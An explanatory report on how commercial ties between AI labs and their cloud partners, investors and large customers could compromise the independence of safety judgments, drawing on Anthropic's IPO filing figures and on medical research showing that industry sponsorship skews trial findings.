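# Commercial ties between AI labs and industry partners, and the independence of safety judgments

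## Commercial ties, safety judgments and what independence means

AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Training and running these models takes enormous computing power, and OpenAI and Anthropic have obtained much of theirs from a few large technology companies. Those companies also invest in the labs, sell the labs' models to their own customers and build the models into their own products. The labs largely decide for themselves how dangerous their models are, whether to release them and what to tell the public. A lab's dependence on its business partners could bias those decisions, and outsiders may have no easy way to tell whether it has. Medicine and auditing have dealt with the same problem for decades, and most of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from those fields.

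### Three judgments about safety

The first judgment is what an evaluation finds. A safety evaluation is a test or study of whether a model can or would cause serious harm, and whether its safeguards hold. An evaluator might examine whether a model could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. Choosing the tests, deciding how hard to push the model and interpreting the results all leave considerable room for discretion. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

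The next step is the decision to release a model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of the company's own leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the advisory group uses two internal reports, one on the model's capabilities and one on its safeguards, to advise whether the model is safe enough to deploy.

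Anthropic's procedure is similar. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026, internal experts draft a risk report. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then make the final decision and inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects a majority of the board. The board and the trust must explicitly approve the decision only when the case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. Otherwise the decision lies with executives, and a chief executive is also responsible for revenue and investor relations.

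The third judgment is what to disclose. When labs release a new model, they publish a system card describing its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic has also committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months. It may redact these reports to protect trade secrets or public safety, or to meet contractual obligations to third parties, so a commercial contract can directly limit what the public reads. Anthropic has also committed to disclosing that each redaction exists.

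People outside a lab can influence its safety decisions at several points, though mostly in limited ways. Legislators set some minimum requirements. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework to show how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Outside evaluators, which test a model or review its developer's safety claims, can publish criticism. Under Anthropic's policy, an external reviewer may comment freely, except on confidential information, but has no vote on release. Anthropic must commission such a review only when a risk report both covers a model above the company's threshold for automating AI research and omits from its public version information that a safety researcher would consider important. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review.

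### Five kinds of commercial tie

Much of what is publicly known about the contracts comes from *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a report by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the competition and consumer-protection agency. The FTC used its legal powers to obtain internal documents from Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet and Anthropic. The documents run to September 2024, so some terms may have changed since. The FTC staff took no position on whether anyone had broken the law.

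Equity is the most familiar tie. A company that owns part of a lab, or has a right to part of its revenue, gains when the lab's models sell. Equity does not always bring formal control. According to press reports cited by FTC staff, Amazon and Google held non-voting shares in Anthropic. Partners can gain influence through other terms. At least one partnership let the partner's executives advise the lab, and at least one gave the partner advance notice of important decisions. Partners varied in how much they used these rights.

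A second tie is the supply of computing power. The cloud companies in the FTC study rented computing capacity to the labs at a discount, and the labs committed to spend a large portion of each partner's investment on that partner's cloud. FTC staff call this circular spending. The contracts and the technical work of moving to another supplier make it difficult for the labs to leave.

Cloud companies also resell models from a range of developers to businesses, through Amazon's Bedrock, Microsoft's Azure AI Model Catalog and Google's Vertex AI. In at least one partnership, the contract effectively barred the lab from releasing a new model on its own before launching it on the partner's cloud. The clause concerns sales and has no evident connection with safety, but it gives a commercial partner some influence over when a model is released.

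Large customer accounts are another commercial tie. A business that builds a product on a lab's model pays the lab according to use, as Snap did when it built its chatbot My AI on OpenAI's models. If a few such customers account for much of a lab's revenue, losing one would hurt the lab financially.

In the last tie, the lab is instead the stronger party, since it can withhold both fees and access from an outside evaluator. The evaluator may receive fees from the lab whose models it tests, and even one that takes no money usually needs access to the models.

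One company can hold several of these ties at once. By 2024 Microsoft had a right to part of OpenAI's profits, served as its exclusive cloud provider, resold its models through Azure and built them into its own office software. It also had an observer's seat on OpenAI's board, which it gave up that year. Microsoft, Amazon and Google also develop their own AI models, as the FTC pointed out when it released the study, so a lab's investor and supplier may also be its rival. A disagreement over one contract could affect all the others, so the ties are best assessed together.

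### Conflict of interest

The scholarly meaning of "conflict of interest" is narrower than the everyday one, which is close to an accusation. In *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, the political philosopher Dennis Thompson (1993) defined it as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest tends to unduly influence professional judgment about a primary interest. Spevick (2003), in *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*, quotes this definition with Thompson's examples of a primary interest (a patient's welfare or the validity of research) and a secondary one (financial gain).

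The Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, built on Thompson's work in 2009. Its committee defined a conflict of interest, in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence judgment or action about a primary one. Thompson's "tends to" could suggest that the judgment is already biased, but the committee says that a conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest has influenced anybody, and that identifying one is a judgment about the situation, not the person in it. Earning money, for example, is a legitimate secondary interest, and the committee objects only when it outweighs the primary interest in a professional decision.

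For an AI lab, the primary interest is a correct and honest judgment about safety, and the secondary interest is revenue, investment or a continued supply of computing power. The analogy with medicine is imperfect because a doctor has a professional duty to put the patient first, while a company has obligations to its shareholders. A lab's obligation to put safety first comes partly from law and partly from its own commitments, such as OpenAI's promise not to deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks.

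The National Academies committee answers two replies that people with a conflict of interest often give: that money would never sway them, and that others should judge the decision and ignore their finances. Outsiders can rarely establish motives, and seriously trying to would be intrusive and slow. Most people affected by a decision would find it just as hard to judge the decision itself, and those with the expertise may be able to do so only after the harm has happened. Many decisions are also close calls with plausible reasons on each side, so whether people accept them depends on whether they trust whoever made them. These problems seem at least as serious in AI, where checking a lab's conclusion may require rare technical skill and access to the model and unpublished test results.

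Conflicts also vary in severity, which the committee measures by the likelihood of undue influence and the seriousness of the possible harm. Likelihood rises with the value of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and the decision-maker's discretion. Seriousness depends on the importance of the primary interest, the number of people affected, and how accountable the decision-maker is to others. A multiyear computing contract with a major investor, combined with evaluations that require subjective judgment about catastrophic risks, would score high on most of these criteria. That is a reason to want strong safeguards, but it is not evidence that a partner has ever changed a safety finding.

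### Independence in fact and in appearance

Auditors have the most developed rules on independence. *Independence*, part of the US Government Accountability Office's auditing standards, requires auditors to be independent both in mind and in appearance. Independence of mind, or independence in fact, means being free from influences that compromise professional judgment. Independence in appearance means that no circumstances would lead a reasonable and informed third party to conclude that the auditor's integrity, objectivity or scepticism had suffered.

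An evaluator's actual independence can differ from how independent it appears. An evaluator that draws all its income from one lab may reach its conclusions honestly, but nobody outside can confirm this, and a sensible reader will discount a favourable report. Another evaluator with no visible connection to the lab may go easy on it out of private loyalty. Appearance matters in its own right because a safety report is useful only if people can rely on it. The Hastings Center, a bioethics research institute, says that conflicts of interest in medicine can undermine trust in research even without evidence that its quality has suffered.

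The National Academies committee warns against a loose category of "perceived" conflicts, because circumstances that look suspicious only to uninformed people could then support a charge against anyone. The GAO test guards against this by relying on an imaginary observer who has the relevant skill and knowledge and weighs all the facts, including any safeguards. Such an observer could conclude little about the independence of Anthropic's safety judgments from Amazon's investment alone. The observer would also want to know what the contract allows Amazon to do, who at Anthropic makes the safety decision and who checks it.

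### Four routes from a tie to a judgment

Deliberate pressure is the simplest way for a commercial tie to influence a safety judgment. *Exploring the IESBA Code*, the International Federation of Accountants' guide to the accounting profession's ethics code, gives an example from auditing. The chief executive of a very important client threatens to fire the audit firm if it takes extra time to examine overseas transactions. An AI lab would face equivalent pressure if an investor threatened to withhold money unless the lab released a model by a certain date. This kind of pressure often leaves evidence, such as messages, contract terms or witnesses.

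A commercial partner often does not have to make a threat to influence a judgment, because the anticipated loss of income is enough. The editor of a small newspaper whose main advertiser is a local car dealer may drop a story about the dealer's faulty repairs for fear of losing the advertising, even if the dealer never calls. An investigator who looks for a demand may therefore find none. GAO treats an audit organisation's undue dependence on income from one client as a threat to independence, whether or not the client has asked for anything.

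Motivated reasoning is even harder to observe because people do not notice themselves doing it. An evaluation team could search for a bug after an alarming result but accept a reassuring one at once. The pattern would be biased even though each decision was defensible on its own. Online Ethics Center's *Conflicts of Interest* explains how researchers with a financial stake can unwittingly skew the enrolment of trial subjects, the choice of statistical methods or even the reading of objective measurements. It describes unintentional bias as potentially a more serious threat than deliberate misconduct because biased researchers are unaware that their behaviour has changed. The National Academies committee also cites research suggesting that even small gifts may influence decisions.

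The fourth route is the choice of who does the judging. Suppose the seller of a house chooses the surveyor. Even if every surveyor in town is honest, some are stricter than others, and the seller can hire a lenient one. The buyer then gets a more favorable report than an average surveyor would have written. The same thing could happen when a lab chooses who leads its evaluation team or which outside evaluator to invite back.

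Anthropic's policy bars a reviewing organisation from having a financial interest in the company, and since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had to approve the choice of reviewer. The policy also discourages using teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies. Read literally, that last condition is weak, because a reviewer that earned nine-tenths of its income from AI labs would meet it.

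### Partners, competitors and the lab's own wish for profit

A lab can have commercial reasons, such as competition, to cut corners on safety even if no investor or cloud supplier asks it to. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, under its revised safety framework, would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival lab had already released a similar one. Anthropic describes a collective action problem in which the least careful companies would set the pace if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections. For that reason, it no longer promises to meet on its own the safety standards it recommends for the whole industry. A lab may also want to make money, for its founders and employees as much as for outside shareholders.

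One way to separate these causes is to consider a lab that doesn't rely on an outside partner. Google DeepMind's parent company has its own data centres and cloud business, so the lab does not depend on an outside cloud supplier as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. But it competes with the same rivals, and its parent wants a return.

The remedies depend on the source of the pressure. To resist pressure from partners, a lab can disclose its contracts, limit how much of its income comes from one source and keep people who manage those relationships out of safety decisions. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Officer review major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with its safety policy. These measures would not slow a race between labs, which calls for rules that bind all of them. Anthropic argues that third parties should decide which developers must make a case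 for safety and whether that case is adequate. A lab's own pursuit of profit should be checked by its board, its legal duties and its liability for harm.

In practice, the causes overlap. An investor who wants growth can strengthen a lab's own desire for revenue without mentioning safety, and a partner that sells competing models adds to the competition. If a lab rushes a model's release, the timing alone cannot show which of these was responsible. Attributing the decision to a partner requires more specific evidence, such as a contract term, a message or a witness's account.

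## How much AI labs depend on partners and large customers

A partner has leverage over a lab if the lab would struggle to replace what the partner provides. Outsiders can now quantify this dependence for one lab, Anthropic, using its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public. The statement appeared on 26 October, and Anthropic amended it three times in November. OpenAI has published nothing comparable, and Alphabet does not report Google DeepMind's finances separately.

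### Anthropic's revenue and computing bill

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, about fourteen times what it was a year earlier. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) attributes roughly 80% of it to business customers that pay by usage. The full business share is probably higher, because the rest came from subscriptions, some of which companies buy for their staff.

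Anthropic's revenue then reached $16.96 billion in the third quarter. Computing and infrastructure cost $9.86 billion that quarter, or 58% of revenue, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) describes how a $974 million profit in the second quarter turned into a $567 million operating loss in the third. Anthropic mainly blamed $2.0 billion of charges for a donation-matching programme and $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts. That gives Anthropic a good reason to sign long contracts, but it must then pay for the capacity even if demand falls.

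*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) adds up Anthropic's minimum payments to the three big cloud companies. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) covers the exit terms of these contracts and of a fourth with SpaceXAI, part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. The table compares the contract amounts with those in an earlier draft of the filing, which Reuters obtained in September.

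| Supplier | September draft | Public filing | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $111.1bn | at least $121.3bn, to July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google that Google fails to fix |
| Amazon | $110bn | at least $110.0bn, to April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon that Amazon fails to fix |
| Microsoft | $31.4bn | at least $44.9bn, to mid-2033 | As above, and it can drop capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver |
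| SpaceXAI | up to $84.5bn | up to $120.5bn, into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in early 2027 |

Anthropic owes the first three minimums, $276.2 billion in all, whether or not it uses the capacity. If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. Spread evenly over the length of the contracts, the three minimums come to about $34 billion a year.

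### Why the totals differ

News reports have given very different totals for Anthropic's commitments. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) summarises Reuters' account of the draft, which gave a total of at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners. Anthropic either could not cancel about 80% of that or had to pay it regardless of use. The 2 November amendment gave a total of $895.4 billion. By 10 November the total was $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

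Part of the gap arose because Anthropic's commitments to Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI grew by about $60 billion between the draft and the public filing. Most of the remaining $320 billion or so probably comes from differences in what each total includes. The November figure covers all purchase commitments and leases, including short-term ones, leases that have not started and contracts signed after 30 September, while Reuters counted commitments to six partners.

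The October version left the total blank, so journalists calculated their own. Kahn's estimate was at least $475 billion for cloud services and up to $750 billion with chip leases included. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) quotes an investor's figure of $637 billion.

The November total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated computing payments mentioned in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Much of that is for Google's own chips, for delivery between 2028 and 2031, and the final price depends on how much capacity arrives.

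The fixed share of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments is harder to determine. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion is subject to conditions or termination rights. The remaining 76% is close to Reuters' 80%, but some of it may not be fixed either, since a contract without a termination right may still require the supplier to deliver before Anthropic pays. The $276.2 billion in cloud minimums, 31% of the total, is a safer lower figure.

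On 30 September, Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to cover the roughly $70.7 billion due over the next twelve months. The later years are more of a worry, because Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of the commitments before the end of 2030, and most of that money will have to come from customers or new investors.

### Large customers

McEachran (2026) reports in *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* that two customers each supplied 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. Total revenue was just under $4.6 billion, so each paid about $550 million. Anthropic has not named them, but some investors guess that they are the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot, according to 程 (2026) in *Anthropic招股书，全招了*. If the guess is right, one of Anthropic's two largest customers belonged to Microsoft, which is also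 Anthropic's investor, supplier and competitor. Both tools also offer models from other labs, so either could move work away from Claude fairly easily.

Anthropic's customer base has since become less concentrated. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer accounted for more than 10% of revenue, and the top five together made up about 25%. Sacra gives the same figures from the amended filing and puts the top five at 21% for the third quarter. If the same five companies led throughout, their share in the first half must have been around 29%.

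Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of each customer's percentage share:

H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

The sum of the squared percentage shares is 10,000 (100²) if one customer buys everything and 100 if a hundred customers buy equal amounts. Squaring makes large customers count for much more than small ones.

For 2025, the two largest customers contribute 12² + 12² = 288 to the index, and the other customers add more. For 2026, the public figures give only a range for the contribution of the five customers, from 5 × 5² = 125 if each has 5% to about 208 if two have 10% each and three share the other 5%. The index has probably fallen, because the remaining customers are probably numerous enough to add little. About 250 of them pay Anthropic more than $10 million a year. Under the US competition authorities' 2023 merger guidelines, a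 market counts as highly concentrated above 1,800.

The result is quite different if the cloud companies count as customers. McEachran reports that 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through Amazon and Google, which resell Claude to businesses. Even if the two had equal shares, they would contribute 2 × 23.5², or about 1,100. In the first nine months of 2026, the share sold through cloud companies was 48%, now including Microsoft, and an equal three-way split would contribute 768. Which calculation is more informative depends on what the businesses that buy through these companies would do if one of them stopped selling Claude. Some would buy from Anthropic directly or through another cloud company. Others have their data, security approvals and budgets with one provider, and might switch to another model there.

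### Losing a 12% customer

If a customer providing 12% of revenue had left at the start of the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would have lost about $2.0 billion in revenue over three months. If its $9.86 billion computing bill had stayed the same, its operating loss would have grown from $567 million to about $2.6 billion. The payments due over the next twelve months would have risen from 104% of annualised revenue to 118%.

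That is close to the worst case. A departing customer frees up capacity, which Anthropic could have used to avoid some of the expensive short-term rentals. Revenue also rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters. At that pace, the company would have made up the loss in about five weeks. The danger is greater in a slump, when several customers might cut back together and no one else needs the spare capacity.

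Customers can leave much more easily than Anthropic can leave its suppliers. Many can reduce their use or end their contracts with little or no notice. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, about a twentieth of the minimums it owes to the three cloud companies. To narrow the gap, it has been offering discounts to customers that sign fixed multiyear deals. But customers may also leave for reasons other than price or quality. Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, reportedly moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product.

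Revenue from a smaller group of customers conflicts more directly with safety. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its usage policy or terms of service. That is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion, so strict enforcement would cost the company revenue even though no large customer has asked for leniency. Not all of these violations concern safety. Some outside experts think much of the revenue comes from people who send Claude huge numbers of queries to train other models.

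### Investments that depend on milestones

Google and Amazon have promised Anthropic money that it receives only under certain conditions. As first announced, Google would invest $10 billion immediately and up to $30 billion later, and Amazon $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion later (Nolan, 2026, *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*).

Google's later funding depends on Anthropic's revenue over the preceding twelve months and on conditions in some of its computing contracts with other companies. If Anthropic misses the revenue targets, Google can defer the part tied to them. Zinner puts the sum still available, which Anthropic can request until December 2030, at up to $20 billion. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), which covers the contracts attached to the filing, puts it at $30 billion.

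Up to $15 billion of Amazon's money becomes available in steps of $5 billion as the companies reach milestones for computing capacity. Amazon also has an option to invest another $5 billion, which would account for the $20 billion it announced. Zinner describes Anthropic as the party that must meet the milestones, but *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, says Amazon's quarterly report refers to milestones that Amazon meets by delivering computing power. The difference matters for safety because, if the money depends on Amazon's deliveries, Anthropic could delay a model without losing any of it.

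Google's revenue targets could create more pressure. If Anthropic held back a model for three months of extra testing, it would lose sales. Google could also postpone its investment if those lost sales left Anthropic's twelve-month revenue below a target. How likely this is depends on how high the targets are, but Anthropic blacked them out, along with Amazon's capacity figures. US rules allow a company to withhold such details if it treats them as confidential and not material to investors.

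The pressure is probably weak at present. Anthropic says it has exceeded the revenue targets in the past, it had drawn none of the Google financing by the end of June, and it has plenty of cash. None of the publicly known milestones involves a release date, a capability level or a safety test result. A lab with only a few months of cash would have much more reason to worry about a similar clause.

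### OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI used to depend almost entirely on Microsoft, then its exclusive cloud provider. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. Microsoft held about 27% of the company afterward, a stake then worth around $135 billion. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, and in return OpenAI committed to buy $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

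Microsoft and OpenAI loosened their agreement again in April 2026. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology, which runs until 2032, became non-exclusive, and OpenAI gained the right to sell its products through any cloud company. OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap.

Without published accounts, outsiders cannot reliably calculate what share of OpenAI's costs goes to Microsoft. The nearest substitute is OpenAI's future spending commitments. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion of signed computing contracts for OpenAI, at face value and including some upper limits. Microsoft's Azure accounts for 34% of that total and Oracle for about 41%. Amazon appears to account for about 19%, and its contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic together come to $248 billion.

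OpenAI has replaced one dominant supplier with three large ones. Its supply is still concentrated, with a Herfindahl index of about 3,200 for its suppliers. How tightly the contracts bind OpenAI is unclear, because the cancellation terms of most are not publicly known. AIStockWire lists $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancellable and none of OpenAI's, but this difference reflects what each company has disclosed and does not show that OpenAI is freer to leave.

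### A lab inside its parent

Google DeepMind gets its money, chips and most of its access to customers from its parent company, which builds the Gemini models into Search, Android and its office software. DeepMind cannot threaten to take its business elsewhere, and the parent can rewrite any contract between them.

But Alphabet's ownership also spares DeepMind some of the pressures that Anthropic faces. No outside investor can defer a payment to DeepMind because revenue has fallen short, and DeepMind does not owe a minimum payment to a rival's cloud business. Alphabet has annual revenue of roughly $400 billion, most of it from businesses other than AI models, so it could survive a delayed model far more easily than a company that sells little else. Alphabet's managers would decide whether to accept the delay, and they are responsible for both the safety of the models and the products that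 use them. Alphabet also earns money from Anthropic as an investor, supplier and reseller, so it has a stake in the sales of one of DeepMind's main competitors.

### Consultation, control and exclusivity

A partner can gain more from a deal than the financial figures show. The FTC's January 2025 staff report found that the cloud companies had also obtained consultation, control and exclusivity rights, such as advance notice of a lab's important decisions. Exclusivity could restrict the lab's use of other clouds or sales of its models through them.

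FTC staff were mainly concerned about competition. They warned that the partnerships could make it harder for labs to switch suppliers and could give the cloud company sensitive technical and business information that its competitors lacked. Both effects could also make a lab's safety judgments less independent. A partner that knows a lab's plans and computing needs can tell when the lab is least able to refuse a request. This is an inference from the partnerships' terms, and the FTC did not report that any partner had used such knowledge to influence a safety decision.

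Exclusivity has weakened since the period the FTC studied. According to the website of GIC, a Singaporean sovereign wealth fund that has invested in Anthropic, the three largest cloud platforms now all offer Claude, though Amazon remains Anthropic's primary cloud provider and training partner.

The circular spending that FTC staff described has changed too. By mid-2026 Amazon had invested about $13 billion in Anthropic, while Anthropic had committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon. Amazon's investment can therefore cover only a small part of that spending, so Anthropic depends more on customers and other investors than it would if Amazon's money paid for all of it.

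### One partner or several

People often respond to concerns about dependence by arguing that a lab with several rival partners is freer than a lab with one. This is largely right. If Amazon objected to a delayed release, Anthropic would still have computing power from Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, and other places to sell Claude. Because the cloud companies also compete for Anthropic's business, a partner that demanded a say over safety would risk losing future contracts to a competitor, and the lab could use that threat in negotiations.

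But existing contracts limit this freedom. Moving work from Amazon to Google would not reduce what Anthropic owes Amazon. Replacement capacity may be scarce and expensive, as the third-quarter loss showed. The partnerships are also linked, because some of Google's financing depends on conditions in Anthropic's computing contracts with other companies, so a dispute with one of those companies could put that financing at risk.

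Dependence is also very uneven. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts Anthropic's yearly commitments at about 4% of Alphabet's total revenue, 2% of Microsoft's and 1.5% of Amazon's. Any of these suppliers could lose Anthropic's cloud business without serious damage, but Anthropic would struggle to replace any of them quickly. Some smaller suppliers depend more on Anthropic than it does on them. Anthropic's contract with Akamai, another cloud company, is worth 39% of Akamai's revenue each year.

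Having more partners also does little to counter an interest they all share. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each own part of Anthropic, sell it computing power and resell its models, so all three gain when Claude sells well. They might all favour an earlier release without coordinating. They would also all lose from a serious accident. Amazon valued its holding in Anthropic at $238.7 billion at the end of September, more than twice the minimum that Anthropic must spend with Amazon. An investor with that much at stake might well prefer caution, at least about harms that would reduce Anthropic's value. It has less financial reason to worry about harms to other people that don't affect Anthropic.

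The SpaceXAI contract is the easiest of the four large contracts for Anthropic to leave, but SpaceXAI, which develops competing models, can leave on the same terms. Anthropic expected its payments to reach $3.1 billion a month in December 2026, or $9.3 billion a quarter, which is almost as much as its entire computing bill for the third quarter. From spring 2027, SpaceXAI could withdraw all that capacity at three months' notice. Doing so would cost SpaceX heavily, since Cape Fear Advisors puts the contract's yearly value at 63% of SpaceX's revenue.

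## How sponsorship changes the findings of medical research

Anthropic's and OpenAI's contracts indicate how much a lab could lose by displeasing a partner. Medicine has the best evidence on whether a financial stake changes what people find when they test a product. Companies fund an estimated 70% of clinical trials, according to *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024). They often test their own drugs. Researchers have been comparing company-funded trials with others for more than two decades.

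### The size of the gap

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, is a systematic review, which means it collects every study that meets criteria set in advance. It was published by Cochrane, an organisation known for such reviews. Lundh and colleagues found 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

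The team expressed the differences as risk ratios, which divide the probability of an outcome in one group by its probability in another. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The ratio for favourable results was 1.27, so if 50 of every 100 studies with other funding favoured the product, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would.

| Outcome | Risk ratio, sponsored against other studies | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
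|---|---|---|---|
| Results on efficacy favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

The confidence interval for harms (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) is so wide that sponsored studies could be much more reassuring than others or somewhat less so. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy, low for conclusions and very low for harms. The weak evidence on harms is a serious problem for anyone who wants to apply these findings to safety testing.

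To assess a trial's quality, researchers usually ask whether it assigned patients to treatments at random, whether staff could predict the next assignment, and whether patients and doctors knew who was getting the drug. They also ask how many patients dropped out and whether the report omitted planned outcomes. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on most of these checks, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who was getting the drug. The Cochrane team therefore concluded that the standard checks could not explain the gap.

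Assessors mostly check whether a trial answered its question soundly, but a sponsor can gain a great deal by choosing the question. Assessors also often lack the trial's original plan, so they may not notice when the published article omits a planned outcome.

### Bending a result without fraud

A sponsor can influence a study without anyone inventing data. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) reported that Cochrane researchers noted several points at which sponsors can have influence, including the framing of the question, the design, the conduct of the trial, the analysis, the choice of results to report and the "spin" in the conclusions.

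A company that wants to show its new painkiller works can test it against a placebo, an old drug that few doctors still prescribe, or the best rival on the market. All three would be legitimate trials, but the new drug is more likely to come out ahead in the first two. Oostrom found that companies chose weaker comparators for the psychiatric drugs they sponsored.

The dose and the choice of patients also matter. A rival drug looks worse if patients get too little of it. Both issues came up in a dispute over St John's wort, a herbal remedy. In 1996 researchers without a company sponsor pooled earlier trials and concluded that the herb worked better than placebo for mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, then backed a trial that found the herb ineffective for major depression. The researchers on that trial criticised the earlier work for inadequate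 doses of antidepressant. Critics replied that the patients in the Pfizer-backed trial were seriously depressed, and that even the herb's strongest advocates did not expect it to help such patients. Both sets of results could be accurate, since they concern different patients.

Researchers can also choose which outcome to emphasise after seeing the data. A depression trial may measure symptoms on several scales and at several times. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of seeming to work on any one measure, it has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of seeming to work on at least one of ten unrelated measures. Real measures overlap, so the chance would be lower, but still well above 5%.

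The choice of when to stop a trial can also bias its findings. If researchers check the data repeatedly and end the trial at the first good result, each check gives a useless drug another chance to look effective. In interviews, clinical trial managers have mentioned early stopping as one way a conflict of interest can affect a trial.

A company may also leave disappointing trials unpublished. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* (Fugh-Berman, 2013) cites an analysis of 546 registered drug trials. Within two years of completion, 32% of fully industry-funded trials had been published, compared with 54% of government-funded trials.

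Even a trial that reports its numbers honestly can mislead through its wording. De Vries, Roest and colleagues (2018), in *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, cite an article on fluoxetine (Prozac). It concluded that the drug's effect was "significantly more marked" than that of placebo, but its main result had a p-value of 0.10, above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

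Readers usually cannot tell how much the sponsor influenced any of these choices. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* examined 192 trials that compared a cholesterol-lowering statin with another drug. Of these, 95 disclosed industry funding, but only 20 of those 95 disclosed the sponsor's role.

### Antidepressant trials in the regulator's files and in journals

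To measure selective reporting, researchers need a list of all the trials, including unpublished ones. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has such a list for the drugs it approves. A company must register every trial it intends to use in an application, specify its methods in advance, and submit the results with the raw data. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients. They then searched for the matching journal articles.

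| FDA's judgment | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 5 | 3 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

The FDA considered 38 of the 74 trials positive, or 51%. Published articles covered 51 of the trials and presented 48 as positive, or 94%. If journals had reported those 51 trials as the FDA saw them, 37 would have been positive, or 73%. Leaving out the unpublished trials therefore raised the share from 51% to 73%, and presenting 11 trials as positive when the FDA had not considered them so raised it to 94%.

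In all 11 of those trials, the drug failed on the main outcome the researchers had named in advance. Nine of the articles left that result out, and the other two gave it less prominence than a positive result on another outcome.

The drugs also looked stronger in the journals than they were. Turner and colleagues measured the benefit as the difference between drug and placebo divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients' results vary. The benefit was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, an increase of 32%. The published benefit was higher for all 12 drugs, by 11% to 69%. The drugs did beat placebo in the complete data, so selective reporting exaggerated a real effect.

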